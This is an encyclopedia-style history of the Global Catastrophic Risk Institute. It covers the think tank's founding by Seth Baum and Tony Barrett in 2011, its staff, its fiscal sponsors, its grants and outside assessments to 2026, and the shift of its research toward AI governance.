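# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: its founding in 2011 and its history to 2026

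## How GCRI was founded and how it first worked

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies threats to human civilization as a whole, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum, a geographer, and Tony Barrett, a risk analyst, founded it in 2011, and Baum has been its executive director ever since. He is also the main source for its early history, because he wrote most of the posts and newsletters that record it, and the outside accounts from those years rely largely on interviews with him and his colleagues.

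### Terms

GCRI uses the term "global catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of an event that would gravely harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Proposed minimum death tolls for such an event vary widely. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite one author who required the death of a quarter of humanity and two others who put the threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. They consider such limits arbitrary because a death toll alone does not show whether the damage lasts. If civilization collapses and never rebuilds, people lose most of what they could have had over the roughly one billion years that Earth should stay habitable. This argument gives welfare in the distant future the same weight as welfare now, an assumption that Baum and Barrett state openly and some critics dispute.

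Some people use the better-known term "existential risk" only for human extinction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it more broadly, for anything that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants go on to achieve. Baum drew this distinction in a conversation with GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, which published its notes as *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). GCRI's usage is close to Bostrom's. When Baum (2015) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, he acknowledged that the overlap often caused confusion there. In short, he said, GCRI works on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm.

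Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe harms are, and compares ways to reduce them. Baum and Barrett apply it to catastrophes by calculating how much an action would lower the probability of a global catastrophe, compared with nobody acting, and dividing that by the action's cost. Ranking actions this way requires cross-risk work, which is research that compares several catastrophic risks or studies how they affect one another. Scientific American's profile of Baum, *Evaluating the Risk of Events That Could End Civilization*, gives an example from his research. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere, and a pandemic or nuclear war then left nobody able to keep up the supply, the survivors would face a second catastrophe.

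A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that lets a smaller project use its legal and tax-exempt status and handles the project's administration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the human level or above. GCRI's early AI risk models dealt with artificial superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

### The founding

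Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate in geography from Pennsylvania State University in 2012, a year after GCRI began. His dissertation was about discounting in climate change assessment, which concerns how much less, if at all, an analyst should count a harm because it is far off in time or space. The answer largely determines how much a permanent catastrophe matters, and Baum had leaned toward one answer for years. As an engineering student he ran a blog on utilitarianism, the view that people should act to maximize total welfare, and readers pointed out that his position implied a focus on the biggest risks. He agreed, saying in Futurism's *These Researchers Want to Prepare Us for the Post-Apocalypse* that "this logic checked out."

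Barrett attended the doctoral program in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a senior risk analyst at ABS Consulting, a Washington firm that carries out probabilistic risk assessments.

The two met in December 2010 at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main academic and professional society. Baum was chairing two sessions on global catastrophic risk there with Vanessa Schweizer, who had been at Carnegie Mellon with Barrett. Baum's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* traces the idea for GCRI to a conversation at that meeting. According to *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, a 2012 series of GCRI posts in which Baum introduced the members, both men wanted careers in the subject, so they then compared many existing organizations and decided that something was missing.

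When asked in 2015 why he had not joined an existing institute, Baum said that he and Barrett saw none able to work across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already studying many risks together, so the gap Baum saw must have been mainly in the methods. He described Oxford's work as more philosophical and GCRI's as more applied, though he admitted this was a bit of a simplification.

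Some outside evidence supports the claim that the field was small. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, later counted seven organizations, including GCRI, that worked on global catastrophic risks broadly, and believed all of them were quite small. The two largest had annual budgets of about $1.1 million each. The claim that none of the others could have taken up risk analysis rests only on the founders' judgment.

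GCRI launched in late 2011, according to Futurism. This agrees with Baum's *February Newsletter* (2015), which gives GCRI's age as just over three years.

### A division of Blue Marble Space

GCRI began in 2011 inside the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, which introduced it to readers as "a division" of the institute and a startup think tank. Although GCRI calls itself an independent nonprofit, Baum and Barrett did not incorporate a charity that year.

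The parent body was also new. Baum interviewed Jacob Haqq-Misra, a climate modeler who had helped launch it, for the first of the 2012 posts. Sanjoy Som founded Blue Marble Space in 2009, at first to promote the use of a photograph of the whole Earth as a common symbol in space exploration. Haqq-Misra was then a graduate student thinking of starting his own research institute. He, Som and a few others met in a Chinatown bar during a San Francisco conference and combined their plans. The Institute of Science became Blue Marble Space's research arm.

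The arrangement was useful because Blue Marble Space had tax-exempt status by 2012. A division of a charity doesn't need to incorporate or apply for its own exemption, because a gift for its work is legally a gift to the parent. Blue Marble Space was in effect GCRI's first fiscal sponsor, although Baum called it the "parent organization". Neither man explained in the interview how donations reached GCRI, who controlled the account or whether the parent kept a share. Haqq-Misra also called GCRI a "sister organization" of the institute, so the tie may have been looser in practice than the word "division" implies. GCRI later moved to a different sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, and so remained a project of a larger charity.

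It made some sense to house the work in a space institute. Astrobiologists, who study life in the universe, are used to thinking about civilization on a scale of billions of years, and Haqq-Misra saw this as the link between their field and the study of catastrophic risk. Baum had already written papers with him, including one on whether contact with extraterrestrials would benefit or harm humanity. In one of the 2012 posts he remarked that few people worked on both aliens and climate policy, and that GCRI and its parent did both, "sometimes in the same study".

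### A think tank without an office

GCRI's people lived in different parts of the world and coordinated by phone and internet, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (A Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs Project)*, its entry in the nonprofit directory Idealist. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) states that the founders planned for remote collaboration from the start. This arrangement also cost little. Baum said in 2015 that a small base of funding kept GCRI running and that it had no physical office.

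The founders had other jobs: Barrett stayed at ABS Consulting, and Baum held a research post in climate decision-making, split between Penn State and Columbia University, until 2012. By March 2015 Baum was the only full-time staff member, and a few others did paid part-time work. He described the rest as "volunteering", in quotation marks, because many were professors and others who took part in GCRI as an extension of their day jobs.

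New members generally joined through Baum. Haqq-Misra had known him since 2008, when both were graduate students at Penn State and a mutual friend brought Baum into their conversations about astrobiology. Arden Rowell, a law professor at the University of Illinois, met him the same year at a Society for Risk Analysis meeting, where he recognized the name on her tag from a paper she had written with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Jianhua Xu, a risk researcher in Beijing, approached him after a session he chaired in Sydney in 2012. She had been at Carnegie Mellon at the same time as Barrett. When Baum introduced her in *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, he and Xu were already working on a survey of how the American and Chinese public see global catastrophic risk.

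Tim Maher and Grant Wilson had no such connection and found GCRI by searching the web. Maher, a master's student in climate science and policy at Bard College, spent nine months as a research assistant through his degree program. Wilson, just out of law school, searched Google for "global catastrophic risks" and wrote to Baum in June 2012 for career advice. According to Baum in *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, Wilson was leading several fundraising efforts within a few months.

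Wilson also brought a paper on international law for dangerous new technologies, which became GCRI's first publication. In the interview that introduced Wilson, Baum criticized the paper for not dealing with the problem of getting states to comply. When GCRI put the text online, readers found that it misdescribed the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, and treated the nerve agent sarin as a biological weapon. Wilson thanked the first reader to point out an error and corrected the passage.

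Members did not have to share Baum's priorities. He cited Rowell as the best example of GCRI's openness to different views. When he asked her how high society should rank these risks, she said that she did not know, and that the money might do more good against diseases people already have. Rowell also said that few lawyers worked on the subject because hardly anyone pays for it and young lawyers have student loans, whereas a professor can take up a public question without first finding a client. Similarly, a think tank with almost no payroll can draw mainly on people whom someone else already pays or who can afford to work unpaid for a while.

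Much of the shared work took place in online meetings, including GCRI's discussion groups on nuclear war and on religion. At the second nuclear war session, on 11 October 2012, Barrett rehearsed a conference talk on how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. GCRI listed Martin Hellman of Stanford as a participant. According to GCRI's *Confronting the Threat of Nuclear Winter*, someone from the US Air Force's Air War College joined a session on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause.

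GCRI also held online lectures. *Tim Maher Gives Lecture on Ambient Intelligence* (2013) documents one from August 2013, on technology that senses and responds to people and how it might raise the risk of totalitarianism. Listeners signed up by emailing Baum, and the lecture ran over Skype or a similar service. GCRI also sent a newsletter and kept a directory of organizations in the field. Some of this work ran late. The lecture took place three weeks late because of a scheduling problem, GCRI forgot to post the February 2013 newsletter until the following month, and it apologized for the delay when it posted the report of the Hellman session.

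The discussion groups changed what at least one member worked on. Haqq-Misra said he was surprised to learn that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear strike might be as high as 1 percent a year, and that this led him to start research on the climatic effects of nuclear war. Baum was more cautious about such numbers when he spoke to GiveWell. His study with Barrett and Kelly Hostetler of war between the United States and Russia gave yearly probabilities that ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how people would respond to a false alarm.

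### What Baum said GCRI was for

Baum's conversation with GiveWell in October 2013 was more about the field than about GCRI. He said that few people were studying strategic questions that cut across risks, such as which risks should get the resources. He did not know whether more research of this kind would prove worthwhile, but thought it worth trying to find out. He also pointed to precautions that would help against many catastrophes, such as larger grain stores, bunkers and better relations between nations. He expected governments to accept these measures more readily if they also helped with hurricanes and droughts.

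By March 2015 Baum had a firmer account of GCRI's purpose. He declined to rank the risks, partly because they affect one another and partly because he thought it was actions that should be ranked. He said some astronomers should perhaps work on asteroids, even though a strike is unlikely, if that is where they can reduce risk most. He added that research isn't worth much unless the ideas reach people who can use them, and he was proudest of GCRI's contact with officials and diplomats, above all on nuclear weapons. He had spoken at the United Nations and at Washington think tanks. In 2013 John Hallam, an Australian disarmament campaigner who valued the work highly, told Scientific American that Baum was not yet "very well known at all". The two men were due to sit on a UN panel the following May.

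The early model brought lawyers, a climate modeler and a colleague in Beijing to GCRI for very little money, and it gave Baum and Barrett access to discussions of nuclear policy. But GCRI had no funds to hire in 2015, and Baum said biological threats were the biggest gap in its expertise. He would have liked about $1 million a year, far more than he had, but most institutional funders ran programs that each covered a single risk.

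He said his biggest mistake had been letting GCRI get caught up in an unfocused mix of projects. He did not blame the network of part-timers and volunteers, but it plausibly contributed, because a director has few ways to steer members who bring their own subjects and salaries.

As a remedy, Baum announced a change of aim in February 2015. GCRI had set out to lead a large community of people concerned with global catastrophic risk while also doing research, and its mission statement included mobilizing the world's intellectual and professional resources. Baum wrote that the community building had succeeded but the research had "simply gone farther", though he gave no measure of either. GCRI would concentrate on its own research, organized around a single study of all the risks and the best ways to reduce them. It kept its grades of outside affiliates and dropped them only later. The newsletter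 announcing the change also welcomed two new Associates: Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher who was to help with biological risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety.

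## Staff and structure in the annual reports

From 2018 on, GCRI published a report at the end of each year. These reports are the main record of who worked there and what they did. Baum is the listed author, and he wrote them partly to raise money. The reports for 2018, 2019 and 2021 first appeared under titles ending in "Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising", and each contains an appeal for donations. The dates and job titles in the reports are probably reliable. Baum's assessments of GCRI's own programs, which he tended to call great successes, are less reliable because he was writing for potential donors.

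### A new sponsor and fewer affiliates

By the end of 2018, GCRI had announced its legal separation from Blue Marble Space and its move to a new sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE). GCRI explained that a project may want a sponsor when it is too small to justify becoming a stand-alone organization, and GCRI was still that small seven years after its founding.

In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report*, Baum praised SEE for providing full administrative support at an overhead rate of 6.5 percent. On GCRI's budget the following year, about $250,000, that would be roughly $16,000, probably less than a part-time administrator's pay.

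GCRI's leaders in 2018 were Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville, the Director of Communications. Barrett and de Neufville did not yet work there full-time. Baum was seeking $1.5 million, and if he raised it, his first step would be to make them full-time.

GCRI cut back its outside affiliates in the same period. Around the start of November 2018, Baum announced in the newsletter that GCRI had removed its Associates and Junior Associates and created a Senior Advisory Council with three members: Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher who had been an Associate since 2015; John Garrick, a veteran of nuclear risk assessment; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, one of the larger institutes in the field. Ó hÉigeartaigh advises GCRI on how to run a research institute, among other things, and Baum sits on the Cambridge centre's advisory board.

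Baum explained the overhaul only in general terms, as a way to align GCRI with its current work and plans. In the annual report he added that it was improving GCRI's mentoring. Until then, mentoring had usually lasted several years and often included a co-authored paper or a reference letter for a job or graduate school. The overhaul also fits Baum's 2015 complaint that GCRI had taken on an unfocused mix of projects, since three advisors bring fewer projects of their own than a long list of affiliates.

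### Growth to five

De Neufville, a political scientist, had been involved in GCRI since 2013 and had held his communications post since 2016. He also co-wrote research papers on nuclear war and on AI. Baum credited him with helping GCRI deal with American and world politics, for instance in its public statements on racism in 2020 and on the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

De Neufville's first full-time year was 2019. Baum had wanted to bring on both him and Barrett, but reported in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) that there was only enough money for de Neufville. Despite the extra hours, GCRI had published only five pieces by the time of the report, fewer than in earlier years. Baum attributed the drop to the timing of peer review, too much caution about quality, and the time de Neufville needed to get up to speed.

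McKenna Fitzgerald joined in 2020 as Project Manager and Research Assistant. She led the team that compiled GCRI's 2020 survey of projects trying to build AGI, coordinated the growing staff, and was central to managing GCRI's program of career advice in 2021. When de Neufville left that December, GCRI promoted her to Deputy Director and added her to its leadership team. In 2022 she spoke for GCRI at outside events, including one in Washington for young people starting careers in their hometowns. Outside GCRI she mentored women, non-binary and transgender people interested in the field.

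Andrea Owe, an ethicist, first came to GCRI in 2018 as an intern working on the ethics of outer space during her master's degree in philosophy. She returned in 2020 as a contractor working on AI ethics, and Baum was pleased enough with the results to hire her full-time as a Research Associate in 2021. She mainly studied the moral standing of nonhumans, and she produced six publications in two years.

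GCRI employed Owe in Norway without an office of its own there. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owe wrote that she worked remotely from Oslo and that Effective Altruism Norway handled the administrative side to make the international arrangement easier. She also had office space with the group. She was a visiting researcher at CSER in Cambridge in April and May 2022, according to her profile there, *Andrea Owe*.

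With Baum and Barrett, these three made a core team of five in 2021. The team had probably fallen to four by the start of 2022, although Baum later dated the peak of five to "2021-2022". De Neufville left in December 2021, and no source names a fifth member for 2022. Baum had written that GCRI would wait for things to settle before hiring again, and GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) mentions no new hire.

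Even in 2021, GCRI had the equivalent of fewer than five full-time staff. Barrett had obtained separate funding for his work on AI standards, which he did through posts at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risks. He remained GCRI's Director of Research throughout.

### Open calls in place of affiliates

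In 2015 Baum said that GCRI would turn from building a community to doing its own research. In 2019 community work was again a major focus, and GCRI began its Advising and Collaboration Program. The program was open to anyone, whereas early members had mostly come through Baum's own contacts. According to GCRI, people could apply with a short email and fit the program around their schedules.

The first round consisted of 40 one-on-one sessions, three group sessions, five group calls on particular themes and one in-person meeting. Not counting staff time, GCRI's main expense was a $150 subscription to an internet phone service. Baum concluded that there was a large unmet demand for career support, especially in places with few other people working on global catastrophic risk. The response shows that people wanted to talk to GCRI, but Baum gave no figures for how many went on to work in the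 field.

The program grew and then shrank with the staff. The table gives the rounds for which GCRI published the number of people it advised.

| Year | Core team | People advised | Introductions made | GCRI Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | More than 50 | 27 | Program not yet started |
| 2021 | 5 | 81 | 44 | 12 |
| 2022 | 4 | 54 | 22 | 4 |
| 2024 | 2, then 1 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

The 2019 figure of more than 50 people seems to use a looser count than the later ones. Baum wrote that GCRI spoke to more than twice as many people in 2021, when it spoke to 81, as in any previous year. That fits the 40 one-on-one sessions in 2019 but not the figure of more than 50, which probably includes people who joined only group calls. If so, the growth between the two rounds was larger than the table suggests.

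From 2021 to 2022, inquiries fell by about a quarter, from 96 to 73, while the number of people GCRI spoke to fell by a third. With de Neufville gone, the staff may have had less time, although people who write in also drop out for their own reasons. The 2022 participants came from 26 countries and ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals. Most wanted to discuss AI ethics, AI policy or the risk of nuclear war.

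For some participants, the advice led to joint work, which had been one of the main purposes of the old affiliate network. Four people from the 2021 round were due to present research at that year's meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Baum expected several co-authored papers to follow. GCRI also used the program to look for possible staff. In 2019 Baum wrote that people he had met through it could work for GCRI if there was enough money. Owe, however, had come to GCRI through her internship, before the program existed.

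Late in 2021, GCRI added a Fellowship Program to recognize people who had made excellent contributions in collaboration with it that year. Ten of the first twelve fellows had gone through the advising program, eight of them in 2021. The program meant that GCRI again had a title similar to the affiliates' title of Associate, though the fellowship recognized work in a given year rather than conferring a continuing position.

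Later groups of fellows were much smaller and more spread out. Two of the three fellows in 2023 worked at new organizations on global catastrophic risk, one in Africa and one in the Spanish-speaking world. In 2024 one fellow worked with GCRI on peace and East Asia, another on links with the insurance industry and on undergraduate teaching, and the third on developing the field in Africa.

### From four to one

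GCRI ended 2022 with plans for a more public role. In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February, Baum had written about nuclear risk on social media and spoken to journalists, and he had come to think that very few people in the field were explaining such events to the public. He expected this kind of outreach to take up a much larger part of GCRI's work in 2023, but within weeks GCRI had lost half its team.

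Baum announced in the 2022 report that Owe would leave at the end of the year "to pursue other activities". He had used almost the same words about de Neufville a year earlier. Owe wrote in her forum post that she was available from January 2023, or earlier for the right position, and was looking for full-time research work at a similar think tank. She did not explain why she was leaving GCRI.

No available source explains why Fitzgerald left. The 2022 report describes her mentoring as continuing and does not mention her departure, but in a January 2023 statement GCRI said it had lost both her and Owe over the past month. Either she decided to leave after Baum had finished the report, or he chose not to announce it there. According to *McKenna Fitzgerald*, a page in The Org's directory of company staff, she later became a research manager at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a program that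 trains researchers in AI safety.

A sudden shortage of money probably does not explain the two departures. At the end of 2022, GCRI had an annual budget of about $350,000 and enough reserves to operate into early 2024. However, it was not seeking money to expand the team, and Baum may have based the estimate of how long the reserves would last on a smaller payroll after Owe left.

GCRI wrote in its January statement that the departures had left a team consisting "exclusively of White males from very similar backgrounds", and that it was not happy about this. The team was now Baum and Barrett, as it had been at the founding. In GCRI's *2023 Annual Report*, Baum called 2023 a relatively quiet year of "learning and transition" in which the two had reconsidered the direction of their work. The advising program continued with a fifth round that August.

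Barrett left the core team in late 2024 to become a Senior Technical Advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Baum explained that the government post prevented him from remaining GCRI's Director of Research, a role he had held since 2011. Barrett instead became a Senior Advisor to GCRI, alongside Ackerman and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Baum no longer listed Garrick among the advisors.

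That left Baum as the only member of the core team. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) is much shorter than the earlier reports he wrote and contains no appeal for funds. In it he said that the team was GCRI's smallest ever and that even the peak of five had been rather small for an organization active for a decade. He partly blamed the field's preference for work on single risks, but added, "I take full responsibility for this."

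He also disclosed that GCRI had considered disbanding, though he did not say how close it had come to closing. He decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute that worked across the risks. He argued that people who study only one risk can recommend something that makes another worse. His admission is easier to believe than the praise in earlier reports, because a director has little to gain from telling donors that he thought about shutting down.

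Baum wrote that he had spent much of 2024 preparing GCRI to do better, including many things he should have done long before. He promised that much of this work would become visible in 2025, but did not list the changes.

### GCRI in 2025 and 2026

A new website was probably one of them. GCRI announced it after the 2024 report and said it expected the old site to go offline soon. Baum's curriculum vitae of May 2025 gives the new address, so the site existed by then. The old site was still online in January 2026. Its team page listed Baum as GCRI's only staff member, with Ackerman and Ó hÉigeartaigh as advisors, but GCRI may have stopped updating the page.

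*Greetings* (Baum, 2026), on Baum's personal website, still listed him as co-founder and executive director of GCRI. His recent work included an August 2026 report on militaries, written with four co-authors from military and security backgrounds. GCRI was therefore still active and still drew on people outside the core team. Nothing on the site points to a new hire.

The advising program seems to have continued too. Baum wrote in *Bio* that it had advised more than 300 students and professionals over seven years, which implies a seventh round in 2025. That total is plausible, since the four rounds in the table account for a little over 200 people and the other three would need to have reached about 30 each.

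GCRI's legal status is harder to confirm. In November 2025 the About page on its old website still described GCRI as a project of SEE, but the page was not fully up to date, since its list of annual reports stopped at 2023. No source mentions a change of sponsor after November 2025, and none from 2026 confirms that SEE is still the sponsor.

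## Who paid for the work, and for which subjects

GCRI's growth to a staff of five depended mainly on two funders. Baum's CV lists 20 items of funding for GCRI between 2011 and 2024, and almost four-fifths of the money came from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Irlam is a private donor whose foundation is based in Los Altos, California. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and some other wealthy donors give through the SFF to groups that work on humanity's long-term survival.

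### The grants

Baum says his list covers only "select major items". The table below combines grants from the same funder for similar subjects and leaves out two grants he worked on for other institutions.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $8,400 | None |
| 2012 | Skoll Global Threats Fund | $8,658 | Social science research on climate change |
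| 2013–2016 | US Department of Homeland Security (three grants) | $135,000 | Catastrophic risks from emerging technologies |
| 2014–2015 | Global Challenges Foundation | $58,000 | Nuclear war; reports on global risks |
| 2015–2016 | US Department of Homeland Security | $50,000 | Failures of cyber authentication |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Safe development of artificial superintelligence |
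| 2017 | Irlam | $15,000 | Geopolitics of AI |
| 2018 | Irlam | $60,000 | Interviews on AGI projects |
| 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $25,000 | None |
| 2018–2019 | Irlam (two grants) | $500,000 | AI projects for 2019 and 2020 |
| 2020–2021 | SFF (three grants) | $397,000 | None |
| 2021–2022 | Irlam (two grants) | $400,000 | AI projects for 2021 and 2022 |
| 2024 | SFF | $53,000 | None |

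The total is $1,810,058. Of this, $1,075,000, or 59 percent, was for work on AI. Irlam's foundation gave $975,000 of that, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave $100,000. Another $483,400, nearly all of it from the SFF, has no stated subject. The remaining grants, about $252,000 in total, were for other named subjects and all began in 2015 or earlier. From 2017 on, every grant for which Baum gives a subject was for AI.

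Before then, GCRI's largest funder was the Department of Homeland Security, which supplied about half of the $360,000 listed up to 2016. The 2015 superintelligence grant was the first AI grant on the list. Baum names Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as sources of that grant, so some Open Philanthropy money seems to have reached GCRI indirectly.

Baum's list has large gaps. In a statement on its finances for 2018 and 2019, GCRI said it had run on $100,000 to $150,000 a year for several years and had used up its funds each year. At that rate, it spent at least $200,000 over 2017 and 2018. Baum lists only $100,000 in new grants available for those two years, because Irlam's $250,000 gift in 2018 was for 2019. The rest must have come from donations he left out or from earlier grants paid in installments.

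At least one SFF gift also seems to be missing from Baum's list. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, which cites five sources for the figure, GCRI had received nearly $450,000 from the SFF by June 2022. Baum lists only three SFF gifts up to that date, worth $397,000, and none before 2020. But GCRI thanked the SFF in its 2019 report for support that year, and one or two gifts in 2019 worth about $50,000 in total would explain the difference. Baum's SFF entries add up to exactly $450,000 only with the 2024 gift, which came too late to be in the forum's figure. The SFF's real total by 2024 was therefore probably about $500,000.

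### Irlam's gifts

Irlam first gave GCRI $15,000 in 2017, followed by $60,000 in 2018 and $250,000 for work in 2019. The last gift was about as large as GCRI's entire budget for the year and mainly paid Baum and de Neufville. In GCRI's announcement, Irlam called the institute "one of the only US organizations working on these issues" and noted how little money it had worked with. He hoped it would expand its research and outreach and so influence how companies and society respond to AGI.

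The gift paid for six projects, most of them on AI governance and ethics. Of the two broader projects, one was to draw general lessons for governing global catastrophic risk, with an emphasis on AI, and the other supported people trying to enter either field. Some of the money labeled as AI funding therefore paid for cross-risk work, so the 59 percent figure somewhat overstates how narrow GCRI's funding was. But GCRI may also have spent part of the SFF's money on AI.

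Irlam's support also helped Barrett start working on AI standards. According to GCRI, it paid for his first outreach to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2021, when the agency was writing a framework for managing AI risks. The outreach went well enough for Barrett to obtain separate funding, which he then used at Berkeley. Baum's list does not include that funding.

For 2022, GCRI announced another $200,000 from Irlam for AI, his fourth year of funding in a row. Relying so heavily on such a small donor was risky. Granted AI, an online database of grantmakers, lists his foundation's assets at $2.9 million and its total giving from 2020 to 2022 at $806,000. If those figures are right, the two grants that Baum dates to 2021 and 2022 made up half of the foundation's giving in those three years, and Irlam could hardly have paid for a much larger GCRI by himself.

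### The $1.5 million goal

GCRI's budget grew from about $140,000 in 2018 to about $250,000 in 2019 and $400,000 in 2021, then fell to $350,000 by the end of 2022. Baum had hoped for faster growth. In 2018 he asked for $1.5 million, or $500,000 a year, to cover three years of full-time pay for GCRI's leaders, plus a modest sum for further hires and contract work. Until then, according to GCRI, it had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year.

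GCRI did not state in its annual reports how much of the goal it reached. Irlam's $250,000 for 2019 counted toward that goal. At the end of 2019 GCRI was again seeking "up to $1.5 million", without subtracting what it had already received, and it gave no target in its 2021 appeal.

By a rough estimate from Baum's list, grants from Irlam's gift in late 2018 to the end of 2021 total $1,097,000, or 73 percent of the goal. The missing SFF money would raise the share to about three-quarters, and small donations slightly higher. However, $700,000 of the listed money was for AI projects, while Baum had wanted to build up the whole organization. Even GCRI's highest reported budget was $100,000 a year short of the plan.

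### Why GCRI stayed small

In the 2018 financial statement, Baum wrote that an organization has to be large to attract the large grants that would make it large. A lack of money also made GCRI less productive. Baum often accepted pay well below the market rate and sometimes took outside work. He and his colleagues did tasks they would have been better off paying someone else to do, and raising money took up time they could have spent on research.

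Baum also repeated his 2015 complaint that funders preferred work on single risks. GCRI had raised more in recent years by emphasizing AI and nuclear weapons. At the end of 2019, it still said that it would especially welcome money for cross-risk work, but that its best funding prospects were again for AI and nuclear weapons.

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford support both explanations, though they fit the one about size better. The Oxford institute also studied many risks but was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 in March 2017, more than the 13-year total on Baum's list for GCRI. Open Philanthropy filed this grant under risks from advanced AI, which fits Baum's complaint about single risks. But it later gave the same institute $3.1 million for its research scholars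 and filed that grant under global catastrophic risks in general. So large sums were available for work across the risks, at least to a well-known institute at a major university.

A newer case counts against both explanations. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, granted $550,000 toward the launch of Global Shield, an advocacy organization that works on global catastrophic risk as a whole. Global Shield was new, yet the grant was larger than any annual budget GCRI reported. The comparison is imperfect because Global Shield lobbies governments, while GCRI mainly does research. Global Shield also held its policy summit in 2024, well after GCRI's main attempt to grow, so funders may have become more open to such work. Even then, a fund for many risks could have a narrow focus. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says that its program concentrated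 in 2025 on competition between the United States, Russia and China.

When GCRI turned to AI, it gained access to only part of the field's funding. The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors concerned with extreme AI risks are unusually focused on technical problems, such as making AI models easier to understand or aligning them with human values. GCRI works on governance and ethics, so many of those donors would probably not have funded it even if it had been larger.

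Government money was even harder to get. Baum said the National Science Foundation and other federal programs preferred to fund work on risks they considered more probable and less speculative. He also said the Homeland Security program that had supported GCRI was no longer active. His list has no federal grants after 2016.

Baum did not mention that funders might doubt the value of the work. In its overview of the field, Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not have a strong understanding of how more funding would reduce the risks, or of the track record of the organizations already working on them. This statement was about the whole field rather than GCRI in particular. No available source gives a funder's reasons for turning GCRI down, so it is unclear how much such doubts mattered.

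Baum had also blamed himself before he took "full responsibility" in 2024. In the 2018 statement he admitted that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser" and said he was getting advice on how to improve. He seems to have improved, since GCRI's budget nearly tripled over the next three years, but he never built a broader base of donors to replace the couple he relied on.

### What outsiders thought of the value

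When Baum asked for $1.5 million, he quoted an outside analysis that had called GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". The analysis was the 2017 edition of a yearly review for people deciding which AI safety groups to support. The reviewer read each group's papers from that year and compared them with its spending. GCRI spent about $117,000, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that does mathematical work on AI safety, spent about $1.9 million. The reviewer then decided to make a significant donation to each.

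The 2018 edition was still favorable but more cautious. The reviewer thought GCRI was too small to work efficiently and that Baum seemed to have done most of that year's work himself. The reviewer saw hiring the existing researchers full-time as a fairly safe way to expand, but added that small groups often become less productive as they grow, because their early output depends on unusually committed founders.

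GCRI's later figures fit this warning. It reported six research papers in 2018 on a budget of about $140,000 and nine publications in 2021 on about $400,000, so the cost per publication roughly doubled. This measure is crude, since the publications varied in length and the budget also paid for outreach and career advice. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from lower productivity. The 2018 cost was low partly because Baum was working for less than the market rate, which an organization can't expect of everyone it hires.

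Another outside donor had reservations about the research. In 2018 the winner of a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who allocates them, gave part of the pool to GCRI. The winner was impressed by its work on nuclear war but advised it to publish less and aim for higher quality. GCRI replied that it had already made changes to do this. In 2019 Baum complained of too much caution about quality, which suggests that GCRI may have overcorrected.

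None of these judgments shows how much GCRI reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, looked for estimates of what donations to AI safety groups achieve, and noted that the yearly reviews had contained no concrete measures of impact and had stopped in 2021. The reviews also focused on papers about AI and largely left out GCRI's other subjects and its private conversations with officials. They are good evidence that GCRI produced a lot of research for very little money, but weak evidence that donating to it made the world safer.

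### Funding after 2022

Irlam's last grant on Baum's list is from 2022, and the list has no grants from anyone for 2023. GCRI still had its reserves that year and had a smaller payroll. In 2024 Tallinn gave $53,000 through the SFF, which would have covered less than two months of spending at the 2022 rate.

Baum lists no new grant for the first months of 2025, and no available source names a funder for the rest of that year or for 2026. GCRI kept working throughout, so it must have had some income, savings or unpaid labor. With only Baum left on the core team, it would not have needed much.

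## What GCRI published as it moved toward AI and beyond

GCRI's publications moved toward AI at about the same time as its grants. None of the 17 journal articles that Baum lists in his CV for 2012 to 2016 is mainly about AI, compared with 14 of the 19 for 2017 to 2021. The share then fell to 2 of the 7 articles dated 2022 to 2025.

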